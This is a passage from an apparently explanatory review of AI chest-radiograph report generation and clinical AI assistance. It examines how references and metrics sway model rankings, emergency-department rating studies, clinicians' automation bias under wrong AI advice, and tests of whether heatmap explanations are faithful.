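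Jeong and colleagues ranked the models on MIMIC-CXR with RadCliQ-v1, a composite metric that draws on RadGraph F1. The references were rewritten in 12 ways while the models' drafts stayed the same, so any change in a score came from the reference. Shortening the normal findings in the references moved the model Libra from first place to second and CheXOne from third to first. Libra was significantly better than CheXOne against the original references. Across the 12 kinds of rewrite, Libra was significantly better in two, significantly worse in six and not significantly different in four.

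A model's score depends partly on how closely its wording matches that of the person who wrote the reference report. On one of the collections, MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal" in about 60% of its reports and MedGemma in fewer than 1%. When o3 merged separate mentions of the heart and mediastinum into that word, MedVersa's average score rose and MedGemma's fell.

An individual report's score can vary much more. In one case, a model missed a small, stable nodule but correctly reported that nothing else was wrong around the lungs. GREEN, a metric that uses a language model to find errors, scored this draft 0.833 against the original reference and 0 against a version of that reference that summarised the normal findings. Neither score accurately describes a report with one miss that was probably minor.

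Some of this sensitivity comes from the experiment's design. One kind of rewrite moved findings into the impression, which the researchers did not score, so a draft could lose credit for reporting them. The sensitivity also depended on the metric. With CheXbert F1 and CRIMSON, a newer metric that ignores normal findings, rewriting the references seldom changed which of two models scored significantly better. Style can still matter to a hospital, whose clinicians may want "no pneumothorax" (no air around the lung) stated explicitly. Jeong and colleagues therefore recommend that a hospital score models against reports in its own style, and that general comparisons use references in several styles. Public leaderboards normally use one reference per case, so a narrow lead on them is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

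### A developer marks its own model

The choice of metric can decide the winner too. Mall and colleagues scored Harrison.Rad 1.5 mainly with their own Findings-Diagnosis score, which accepts synonyms and gives no credit when a draft contradicts the reference. They also had a language model judge the same comparison. The version they call Harrison.Rad 1.5+ can consult the company's other models. On ReXGradient, a public collection of chest radiographs and reports, the three measures each put a different system first:

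| System | RadGraph F1 | Findings-Diagnosis score | Judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 0.124 | 49.7% | 68.9% |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5+ | 0.142 | 43.1% | 73.0% |
| CheXOne (reasoning version) | 0.238 | 47.1% | 65.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.208 | 50.5% | 61.0% |

Mall and colleagues consider the language model's assessment the most reliable measure here, because many ReXGradient reports are highly structured and automatic matching works poorly on them. That is plausible, but their own system leads only on this measure. To their credit, they published the results for all three.

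Mall and colleagues' more striking result comes from a mock version of the examination that UK radiologists take to qualify. Each sheet had 25 abnormal radiographs, and a language model gave each written answer up to five marks. Harrison.Rad 1.5+ passed 10 of 16 sheets, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and MedGemma passed none. In a mock of an older format, in which about half the radiographs were normal, Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed 24% of 70 sheets and Harrison.Rad 1.5+ passed 16%. Mall and colleagues attribute the difference to Harrison.Rad 1.5+ describing abnormalities on normal radiographs.

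The real examination is not public, so the company assembled the cases, estimated the pass mark and chose the marker. It also ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, while allowing Harrison.Rad 300. A full answer on a complicated radiograph may not fit into 100 tokens. The company's models probably have an advantage on plain radiographs, but the other models' failure to pass is weak evidence of how large that advantage is, and newer versions of the general models have since appeared.

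The earlier Harrison.Rad 1 had less favorable results in an outside evaluation cited by Mall and colleagues. The Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology ran the evaluation with 113 participants and 117 cases. The participants found the model's reports clinically acceptable in 65.4% of ratings, and radiologists' reports in 79.6%.

### The emergency-department comparison

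Blinded rating doesn't depend on matching words, because a specialist can recognise the same finding in different language. A common scale is RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology developed for radiologists to review one another's work. A score of 1 means that the reviewer agrees with the report, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means an unacceptable miss. An added "a" means that the disagreement is unlikely to matter clinically and "b" means that it is likely to, so the worst score is 3b.

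*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this scale to rate reports for 478 adults who came to the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital with a fever or respiratory symptoms between January 2022 and April 2025. All had a chest radiograph and a chest CT scan on the same day. Five models each wrote a report from the frontal radiograph alone, with no history or earlier images: AIRead (Soombit.ai, Korea), Lingshu (Alibaba), MAIRA-2 (Microsoft Research), MedGemma (Google) and MedVersa (Harvard University).

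Three thoracic radiologists then rated the five model reports and the radiologist's original report for every patient, in random order and without being told the source. They could see the radiograph but used the CT scans only later, for a separate analysis. Each source received 1,434 ratings, three per patient. Besides assigning RADPEER scores, the raters judged whether the report was fit for clinical use, whether it contained a hallucination and how clear its language was.

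| Source of report | Score 3b | Score 2b or 3b | Acceptable as is or after minor edits | Acceptable as is | Hallucination | Clear language | Median words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 30.3% | 74.3% | 43.5% | 0.1% | 78.1% | 5 |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 20.3% | 84.5% | 58.2% | 0.3% | 82.9% | 10 |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 27.9% | 71.4% | 42.9% | 5.4% | 69.7% | 275 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 65.6% | 37.3% | 17.4% | 78.4% | 19 |
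| MedVersa | 25.9% | 38.4% | 63.7% | 39.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% | 46 |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 57.1% | 41.1% | 25.3% | 11.0% | 88.0% | 32 |

AIRead did better than the hospital's radiologists on every measure except hallucination, where the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The other four models received more 3b scores than the radiologists. Clearly written reports were not necessarily accurate, as Lingshu's were among the clearest but had by far the most serious errors. Lingshu missed all nine cases of air around the lung, while AIRead and the radiologists each caught seven.

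Lim and colleagues disclose in their 2025 preprint that one of the two senior authors is chief technical officer of Soombit.ai, the company that made AIRead, and the other is its medical director. Both own shares in the company and had leading roles in conceiving and supervising the study. The first author, who has no ties to Soombit.ai, controlled the data and ran the analysis. This makes interference with the numbers less likely, but the senior authors still had influence over which models to compare, on which patients and by which criteria.

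Some of those choices may have favoured AIRead. In the study's supplement, Lim and colleagues report that its initial training data comprised about 14 million chest radiographs with reports, from 11 large Korean hospitals and from hospitals and clinics in the United States. AIRead had therefore probably learned the brief Korean style that the raters were used to. They do not say whether the test hospital was one of the 11. The study ran the other models without adaptation, and used the small version of MedGemma with the prompt "Describe this X-ray". MAIRA-2 can use a side view, an earlier examination and the reason for the request, but received none of them. AIRead is for research only and has no regulatory clearance.

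The raters counted information as a hallucination only if a single frontal radiograph could not supply it, such as a measurement, a patient's history or a comparison with an earlier image. False findings did not count. When Lingshu reported a breathing tube in a patient who had none, Lim and colleagues classed it as a false positive. AIRead's hallucination rate of 0.3% therefore means that it almost never referred to things outside the image, but the rate does not measure how often it reported abnormalities that were absent.

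### How good were the radiologists?

A rate of 13.9% for serious, unacceptable misses is high for professional reports, and AIRead's advantage over the radiologists depends on it. Residents, who are still in training, read most of the radiographs from the first two years, which made up about three-quarters of the total. Board-certified radiologists read the rest during a national strike by junior doctors, when they had to cover the emergency department on top of their usual work. Their reports received a 3b in 15.8% of ratings, compared with 13.3% for the earlier reports. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the strike may have made radiologists look worse than they normally are. They also note that some radiologists may have seen the CT scan before they finished the report, which would have made them look better.

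Report length also affects the comparison. A radiologist who writes five words in a busy emergency department may leave out a known enlarged heart, and a rater can count that as a miss. The raters also assessed all six reports on a patient in one session, so a finding in one report could draw attention to its absence from another. Blinding can't have been complete either, because raters could tell a 275-word MedGemma report from a radiologist's five-word report by length alone. AIRead's reports were the closest in length to the radiologists'.

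The CT results help explain AIRead's advantage. Of 257 patients whose CT showed an opacity in the lung, AIRead's reports mentioned it in 200 and the radiologists' in 156. Of the 221 patients without one, AIRead wrongly reported an opacity in 65 and the radiologists in 33. For pleural effusion, AIRead found 138 of 202 cases, with 22 false positives, and the radiologists found 87, with seven false positives. Detecting more disease with more false alarms may be worthwhile in an emergency department, where missing a pneumonia can be dangerous, but less so in a clinic where most patients are well and each false finding may lead to another scan.

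The raters often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa measures how much several raters agree beyond what chance would produce, from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement. For score 3b, it was 0.389 over all reports and only 0.069 for AIRead's. Kappa tends to be low when a score is rare, and all three raters agreed on whether to give a 3b for 86% of AIRead's reports, almost always deciding against it. But they hardly ever agreed on which of its reports were seriously wrong. Based on the published figures, at most three of AIRead's 478 reports, and at most 21 of the radiologists', received a 3b from all three raters.

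Most of the 3b scores therefore reflect the opinion of one or two specialists. This alone does not explain AIRead's lead, since the same three people rated every source, but other raters could have produced quite different percentages. Agreement on clarity of language was worse than chance, partly because one rater consistently marked down MedGemma's long lists.

### Other comparisons and their quality

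An earlier study of the same line of models reached a different result. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version of AIRead on 2,145 radiographs. Four radiologists said whether they would sign each report as their own without changes. They accepted 70.5% of the model's reports, 73.3% of the radiologists' reports and 29.6% of the reports by GPT-4Vision, a general-purpose model of that time.

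In the emergency-department study, the nearest equivalent rating is "acceptable as is", which raters gave to 58.2% of AIRead's reports and 43.5% of the radiologists'. The model's share was lower than in the other study, but the radiologists' share was 30 points lower, so the model came out ahead. The patients, raters and model version all differed between the studies, so this reversal is not good evidence that the model improved. It does illustrate how much a finding of "better than radiologists" depends on which radiologists wrote the reports and the conditions they worked under.

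ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) summarises a third comparison, with results between those of the other two. AI reports were about as acceptable as radiologists' reports under the standard criterion but needed revision more often. They were again more sensitive and less specific. Most of the thoracic radiologists surveyed did not think AI reports were reliable enough to replace radiologists' reports.

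*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviews 101 peer-reviewed studies published up to May 2026. Of these, 36 concerned chest radiographs and only five were prospective or took place in real clinical work. The reviewers judged 15 studies to be at moderate risk of bias, 72 at high risk, 14 at serious risk and none at low risk. Researchers repeatedly failed to say how they had handled cases where the model produced no report or an unusable one. Leaving these cases out makes a model look better than it would be in a hospital, where someone has to deal with them.

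Only 36 of the 101 studies reported any outcome of direct clinical interest, such as human ratings of quality, errors or time. Definitions varied so much that Huang and colleagues could not combine any two studies in a meta-analysis. They also found that raters' approval of a report does not guarantee its safety. In one study, at least half the raters judged AI reports of chest radiographs equivalent or preferable to clinicians' reports in 77.7% of cases from one dataset and 56.1% from another, yet both kinds of report contained clinically significant errors.

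The review contains an error about the study by Hong and colleagues. Its text gives the model's false-positive rate as 11.3%, or 1,527 of 8,580 ratings, but 1,527 is 17.8% of 8,580. The text evidently uses the wrong count, because the review's summary table gives 971 of 8,580, which is 11.3%, and lists 1,527 as the number of false-negative ratings for radiologists' reports. The abstract by Hong and colleagues gives no false-positive counts, so this correction relies on the review's table and the arithmetic. On those figures, the model had a higher false-positive rate than the radiologists (11.3% against 9.7%) and a slightly higher false-negative rate (18.5% against 17.8%).

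### A report is not a diagnosis

All these comparisons, except those with CT, treat a radiologist's opinion as the standard, either in the reference report or in the rating, but radiologists differ a great deal. The news article *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* describes an experiment in which five radiologists read chest radiographs without AI. Their sensitivity for abnormalities ranged from 54.2% to 80.7%, and their specificity from 84.9% to 93.4%. A model that agreed perfectly with the least sensitive reader would miss nearly half the abnormalities and still score perfectly on any metric that used this reader's reports as references.

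Opinions can also shift during a study. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes an experiment in which the acceptability of AI reports rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. One possible reason is that the radiologists got used to the model's style, which would raise the score without making the reports more accurate.

Experts can also agree with each other and still miss an abnormality. One patient in Seoul was a 66-year-old woman with a fever. Every reader judged her chest radiograph normal, but the CT scan showed faint opacities in both lungs that suggested pneumonia. A draft that called the radiograph normal would have received a RADPEER score of 1. In the whole sample, the radiologists reported 33% of the radiographs as normal, but only 16% of the CT scans were normal.

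Much of that gap reflects the limits of radiographs. Neither the radiologists nor any model found the ten cases of miliary nodules, which are tiny spots scattered through the lungs, and calling all of these misses reading errors would be unfair. CT is also an imperfect standard. A single radiologist reviewed each scan, software extracted the findings from the written reports, and an opacity on CT may be infection, fluid or a tumour. Telling which requires a biopsy, a laboratory test or observation of how the illness develops.

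Restricting a test to patients who had a CT scan introduces a different bias, because doctors tend to order a CT when a patient looks ill or the radiograph is inconclusive. Most people who have a chest radiograph never have a CT. To find out what a draft report missed in those patients, a hospital would have to follow them for weeks or months and see who came back.

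## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong AI advice

A model's accuracy is not enough to predict how accurate clinicians will be when they use it. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases. If clinicians who see its output reach the right diagnosis in 85 of those 90 cases and in 3 of the other 10, they are right in 88. Their accuracy also depends on how readily they accept good advice and reject bad advice, which only an experiment with clinicians can measure.

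*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but physicians who could consult it scored 76%, against 74% for those who could not. In an imaging study, five radiologists in Munich read chest radiographs from 1,200 patients without AI and with each of four commercial tools. None of the tools consistently improved their accuracy, and some increased false positives, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*.

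Wrong advice can do harm in two ways. A clinician can adopt a wrong suggestion (an error of acceptance, also called an error of commission) or miss something because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, can lead to either.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Much of the concern about automation bias in radiology goes back to a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, which helps doctors decide what a patient needs next. Each mammogram came with a rating that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

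| Experience | Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped but did not fully protect the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in practice. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that could send a healthy woman for further tests.

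These percentages compare different mammograms, not the same mammograms with and without AI. Some of the 12 may have been hard to rate anyway, so the drop doesn't show how many errors the suggestions caused. The system was also simulated, its 30% error rate in the main set was far above that of products in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level of experience are susceptible to wrong advice, but it is a weak basis for estimating how often such advice would mislead them at work.

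Experience gave more protection in a smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, too few to show that experts are immune to false AI marks.

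Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were better at overturning a wrong first opinion from an AI than one from a person, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. But final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%, against 85.0% when a person did), because the AI raised more false alarms.

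### Cancers that the software did not mark

Errors of omission are harder to notice because clinicians have no suggestion to question. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of these errors led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammography cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. The researchers had picked many cases on which the product failed, including 14 cancers that it missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI.

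False marks had no such effect. On the 14 cases where the AI had wrongly marked something, readers' specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the AI. The low unaided figure suggests that these mammograms looked suspicious to people too. Readers could therefore still dismiss a mark, but they searched less successfully when there was no mark.

The eye-tracking data help only a little to explain why. Readers made 0.44 fixations per second on the missed cancers with the AI and 0.47 without it. Fixations also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but AuntMinnie reports this change for the missed cancers, while the conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), reports it for the cases with false marks. The loss of sensitivity is much larger than either difference and matters more to a hospital, although a study with ten readers and deliberately difficult cases cannot show how large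 it would be in ordinary screening.

### The PulmoFoundation trial

Researchers need an unaided diagnosis of each case to separate errors caused by AI advice from those clinicians would have made anyway. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists at a single Chinese hospital diagnosed 658 cases twice, at least four weeks apart, once with predictions from the team's model, PulmoFoundation, and once without. The pathologists were randomly assigned to start with or without the AI. The four tasks included telling benign from malignant tissue during surgery and identifying where a tumour had started. PulmoFoundation takes slides as input and outputs a category, not text, so the results may not carry over to vision-language models.

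The eight pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the AI, below the 97.7% the model achieved alone. The less experienced pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and the senior ones 4.4. Together they received 120 wrong predictions from the model, and their final diagnoses matched 93 of these (77.5%).

That percentage makes the pathologists look far more suggestible than they were. In 81 of the 93 matches, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Three of the four tasks had only two possible answers, so a pathologist who was wrong automatically agreed with a wrong model. Only 12 of the 93 were right unaided and wrong with the AI. The published counts allow a full breakdown:

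| AI prediction | Diagnosis without AI | Cases read | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4,347 | 4,327 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 797 | 473 | 324 |
| Wrong | Right | 34 | 22 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 86 | 4 | 82 |
| Total | | 5,264 | 4,826 | 438 |

Pathologists were right unaided in 34 of the 120 readings where the model's prediction was wrong. The wrong advice apparently led them to change 12 of those 34 diagnoses (35%) to incorrect ones. When the prediction was right, they changed only 20 of 4,347 correct diagnoses (0.5%) to incorrect ones. This difference suggests that wrong advice had a real effect, but the model probably erred on harder cases, where pathologists might change their diagnosis even without advice. The 35% is also imprecise because the 120 readings came from only 15 cases, each read by all eight pathologists.

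In total, 32 diagnoses were right without the AI but wrong with it. These were the 12 that followed a wrong prediction and 20 made despite a right one. Another 477 were wrong without the AI but right with it, about 15 times as many. Half the pathologists made their unaided diagnosis after the one with the AI, and some differences in both directions must be ordinary inconsistency between readings.

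The net benefit depends on the model rarely being wrong. If pathologists responded to right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the trial, and the model's errors were unrelated to theirs, the advice would do more harm than good once the model's accuracy fell below about 75%. This threshold is only a rough guide, since pathologists might trust a worse model less, but it shows why a hospital can't assume the same benefit if the model performs worse on the hospital's own slides.

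The 81 shared errors may also do harm that these counts don't measure, because a pathologist who is wrong and sees the same answer from the AI has less reason to look again or ask a colleague. Average confidence in the trial rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10 with the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents changed their confidence but not their rating after seeing AI output, and the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

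### Anchoring on a number

Some advice is a number, and a clinician can move part of the way towards it. Anchoring is the tendency for a piece of information, such as an AI estimate, to pull a later judgement towards itself. Researchers often measure the pull as the weight of advice:

w = (F − I) ÷ (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

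In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make this kind of estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI model. In each round they judged half the images under time pressure. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI was wrong after seeing its wrong estimate.

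By the same definition, the PulmoFoundation figure is 0.2%, or 12 of 5,264. Much of the difference is probably due to the models' error rates, since Rosbach and colleagues' model made substantial errors on about half the images. Rosbach and colleagues also counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a minimum for one kind of DNA test, so a shift from 24% to 26% could turn a right answer into a wrong one. The experts never repeated the task without AI, so nobody knows how many answers would have crossed 25% anyway.

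In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier estimate, and time pressure increased the AI's influence. Experts did not change correct estimates to wrong ones more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

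Rosbach and colleagues note that it is generally rational to move towards independent, well-meant advice, giving it about half the weight. An expert who looked again without seeing the AI's number might also move towards it, because both were approaching the truth. The changes from right to wrong answers are therefore better evidence of harm than the anchoring effect.

### When the wrong advice is fluent text

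Any of the many statements in a draft report may be false, and the draft may also omit a finding. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to turn the original reports of 20 chest CT scans into drafts, and planted one to three errors in half of them. Three readers, a radiologist and two residents, edited these drafts for some scans and a standard normal template for others. An independent radiologist then counted clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

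The median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds. The final reports averaged 0.27 significant errors with the drafts (about 8 errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 with the template (about 11 in 29), a difference that chance could explain. Only about 15 of the reports began with a faulty draft, so the pilot could easily have missed a serious increase in errors among them. Acosta and colleagues do not say how many planted errors survived editing. Their software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, true or false, which would have drawn attention to invented findings but not to missing ones. Four of the seven authors work part-time for the company a2z Radiology AI.

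A much larger experiment used short diagnostic advice instead of whole reports. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice, including the errors it naturally made. When the suggested diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a brief answer or step-by-step reasoning gave the same diagnosis in about 25% to 31% of cases. Those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses gave its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases.

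The result is surprising, because one might expect a list of alternatives to encourage doubt. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and some may have been easier to spot. Each radiologist also saw each case only once, so the percentages include radiologists who would have made the same mistake unaided, as did the raw agreement figure in the PulmoFoundation trial.

Persuasive writing seems to make wrong advice more dangerous. In an experiment by Jiyoung Song's team in Seoul, ten readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with diagnoses and reasons from OpenAI models. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, better-written reasons made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, four of five readers accepted a well-argued but wrong diagnosis of a chest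 wall tumour. Greater expertise reduced the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by nearly half.

Wrong text can also change how a doctor manages a patient even when the doctor categorises the case correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast imaging simulation in which residents received wrong risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. An experiment that scored only the category would have missed these errors.

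Clinicians' habits may also change with use. In the experiment where radiologists came to accept more of the AI drafts, their time per chest radiograph also fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds over seven batches, according to a summary of *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*. They may have become better at checking the drafts, or they may have checked them less. Planting a few errors in the early and late batches would help show which explanation is right.

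### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

**Reading first without AI.** Asking clinicians to form their own opinion before seeing the advice sounds sensible, but the one direct test offers little support. Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan gave six breast radiologists AI suggestions for 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of them by one category. As AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports, readers followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when it appeared first. When they had already made their own assessment, they abandoned a correct answer for the wrong suggestion in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since the first could include readers who would have been wrong anyway. Even so, a third is a high rate for people who had just reached the right answer themselves. Recording the first opinion would at least let a hospital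 see when advice had changed it. (Heatmaps roughly halved both rates, but explanations brought no significant improvement in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.)

Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The PulmoFoundation results give some reason to try this. The pathologists did not see the model's confidence, but all 120 wrong predictions came from the third of cases in which its confidence was lowest. It is uncertain whether a display would have helped, because the average stated probability in that third was still 89%, which a busy pathologist may not see as a warning. Guo and colleagues leave this question for future trials. A vision-language model would need a confidence estimate added before it could display one.

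Withholding the least confident third of PulmoFoundation's predictions would have lost far more correct diagnoses than it saved. It would have removed every wrong prediction, and with them the 12 harmful changes that followed wrong advice. But clinicians' accuracy in that third rose from 77.0% to 87.0% with the AI, a net gain of about 195 correct diagnoses over 1,936 readings. A stricter cut-off might do better, but a hospital would have to choose it on one set of cases and test it on another.

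In detection tasks, hiding low-scoring outputs also risks errors of omission. The product in Chen's study displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. Raising that threshold would hide some true marks along with the false ones, and readers coped worse with missing marks than with false ones. Chen's team therefore advise developers to minimize missed cancers. They also warn against adding marks, because median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

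Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model advice with deliberate errors in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the advice without the added errors. Wrong advice therefore still affected trained physicians, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

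### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on AI may become worse at working without it. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly, in colonoscopy, where a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. Researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%).

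The fall is large enough to matter to patients, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But the study had no comparison group working without the software, and differences in patients or season may have affected the result. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts. We don't know whether radiologists or pathologists would lose skill in the same way. The PulmoFoundation trial found no significant evidence that the effect of AI depended on whether pathologists used it first or second, but a few hundred cases reveal little about the effect of years of daily use. A hospital could check for a decline by having its clinicians read a sample of cases without AI before it introduces the model and at intervals afterwards.

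## Tests of whether explanations are true and useful

Many developers attach an explanation to each answer because clinicians might resist wrong advice better if they could see what it was based on. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and useful if it helps a clinician tell right answers from wrong ones. It can have one property without the other. A box around a suspected fracture can be useful because it lets a radiologist check the bone, even if the model based its answer on something else. A complete record of the model's calculations would be faithful, but no clinician could use it.

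### Four kinds of explanation

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced an answer. Region linking attaches each written finding to a box or outline on the image. Written reasoning, often called chain-of-thought, is text in which the model sets out steps towards its answer. A confidence estimate is a number, or a label such as "high" or "low", for how likely the answer is to be right.

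The model writes its own reasoning and, in some systems, draws its own boxes, so these can contain errors like any other output. Heatmaps come from separate software that examines the model's internal calculations. The best-known method, Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), has four steps:

1. The image encoder computes many features for each cell of a grid laid over the image. Call the strength of feature k in cell i Aₖ(i).
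2. The software takes the model's score for its answer, such as "yes" in reply to "Is there a pleural effusion?" It calculates how much that score would change if each feature became slightly stronger in each cell. This rate of change is the gradient.
3. It averages each feature's gradient over all the cells to get a weight, wₖ. A positive weight means that the feature supports the answer.
4. In each cell, it multiplies every feature's strength by its weight, adds the results and replaces any negative total with zero:

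H(i) = max(0, w₁A₁(i) + w₂A₂(i) + …)

Suppose there are only four cells and two features, with weights of 0.5 and −0.4:

| Cell | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Weighted sum | Heatmap value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Upper right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lower right | 3 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A Grad-CAM map depends on the score for one particular answer, so it changes with the question. Mall and colleagues, who adapted Grad-CAM for Harrison.Rad 1.5, report that asking about a collapsed lung and asking about rib fractures produce different maps of the same radiograph. They can also make a separate map for a single word, such as "left".

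A gradient-based heatmap can misrepresent what the model used. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which may differ from the effect of removing the region. In many modern encoders, the features in one cell also carry information from other cells, so the brightest cell may not be where the evidence is.

### Testing heatmaps on edited radiographs

Testing a heatmap's faithfulness is difficult because nobody knows in advance which part of the image the model relied on. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, selected cases where they could find out. They started with chest radiographs on which experts had drawn a box around a finding, and asked six open models whether the finding was present. They kept a case only if the model's answer was correct, changed when an image-editing model removed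 the finding from inside the box, and stayed the same when they edited the rest of the image.

In the 3,940 samples that remained, the answer depended on what was in the expert box, so a faithful heatmap should have highlighted that area. The researchers turned each heatmap into boxes and measured intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the heatmap and expert boxes divided by the total area they cover. The table gives average IoU for three of the 11 existing methods and for the team's own MedFocus when models answered directly.

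| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

None of the existing methods reliably found the evidence. On VinDr-CXR, only 12% of the area that Grad-CAM marked lay inside the experts' boxes. Gradient-weighted attention beat Grad-CAM on the other two datasets, but probably because it marked nearly the whole image. Its boxes contained essentially all of the expert regions, and on VinDr-CXR more than 90% of what it marked lay outside those regions.

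MedFocus blacks out one anatomical region at a time, such as the left lung, and measures how much less probable the model's original answer becomes. Part of its advantage comes from the benchmark's design. Both the method and the benchmark define evidence by what happens when a region changes, and MedFocus uses the anatomical regions defined in ImaGenome, where its lead is largest. On VinDr-CXR it barely beat occlusion, an older method that also covers parts of the image. The benchmark also leaves out every wrong answer, where clinicians most need an explanation, because the researchers had no way to establish what should have explained it.

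Mall and colleagues object to overlap as a measure because a map can highlight the right area without matching its edges. They instead count a hit when the highlighted region falls within the one a radiologist marked. Harrison.Rad 1.5 had a hit rate of 78.7% on fractures. On chest radiographs its hit rate was 90.2%, though only 61.2% of its answers were correct. They take the chest radiograph result as evidence that the model bases its answers on the image.

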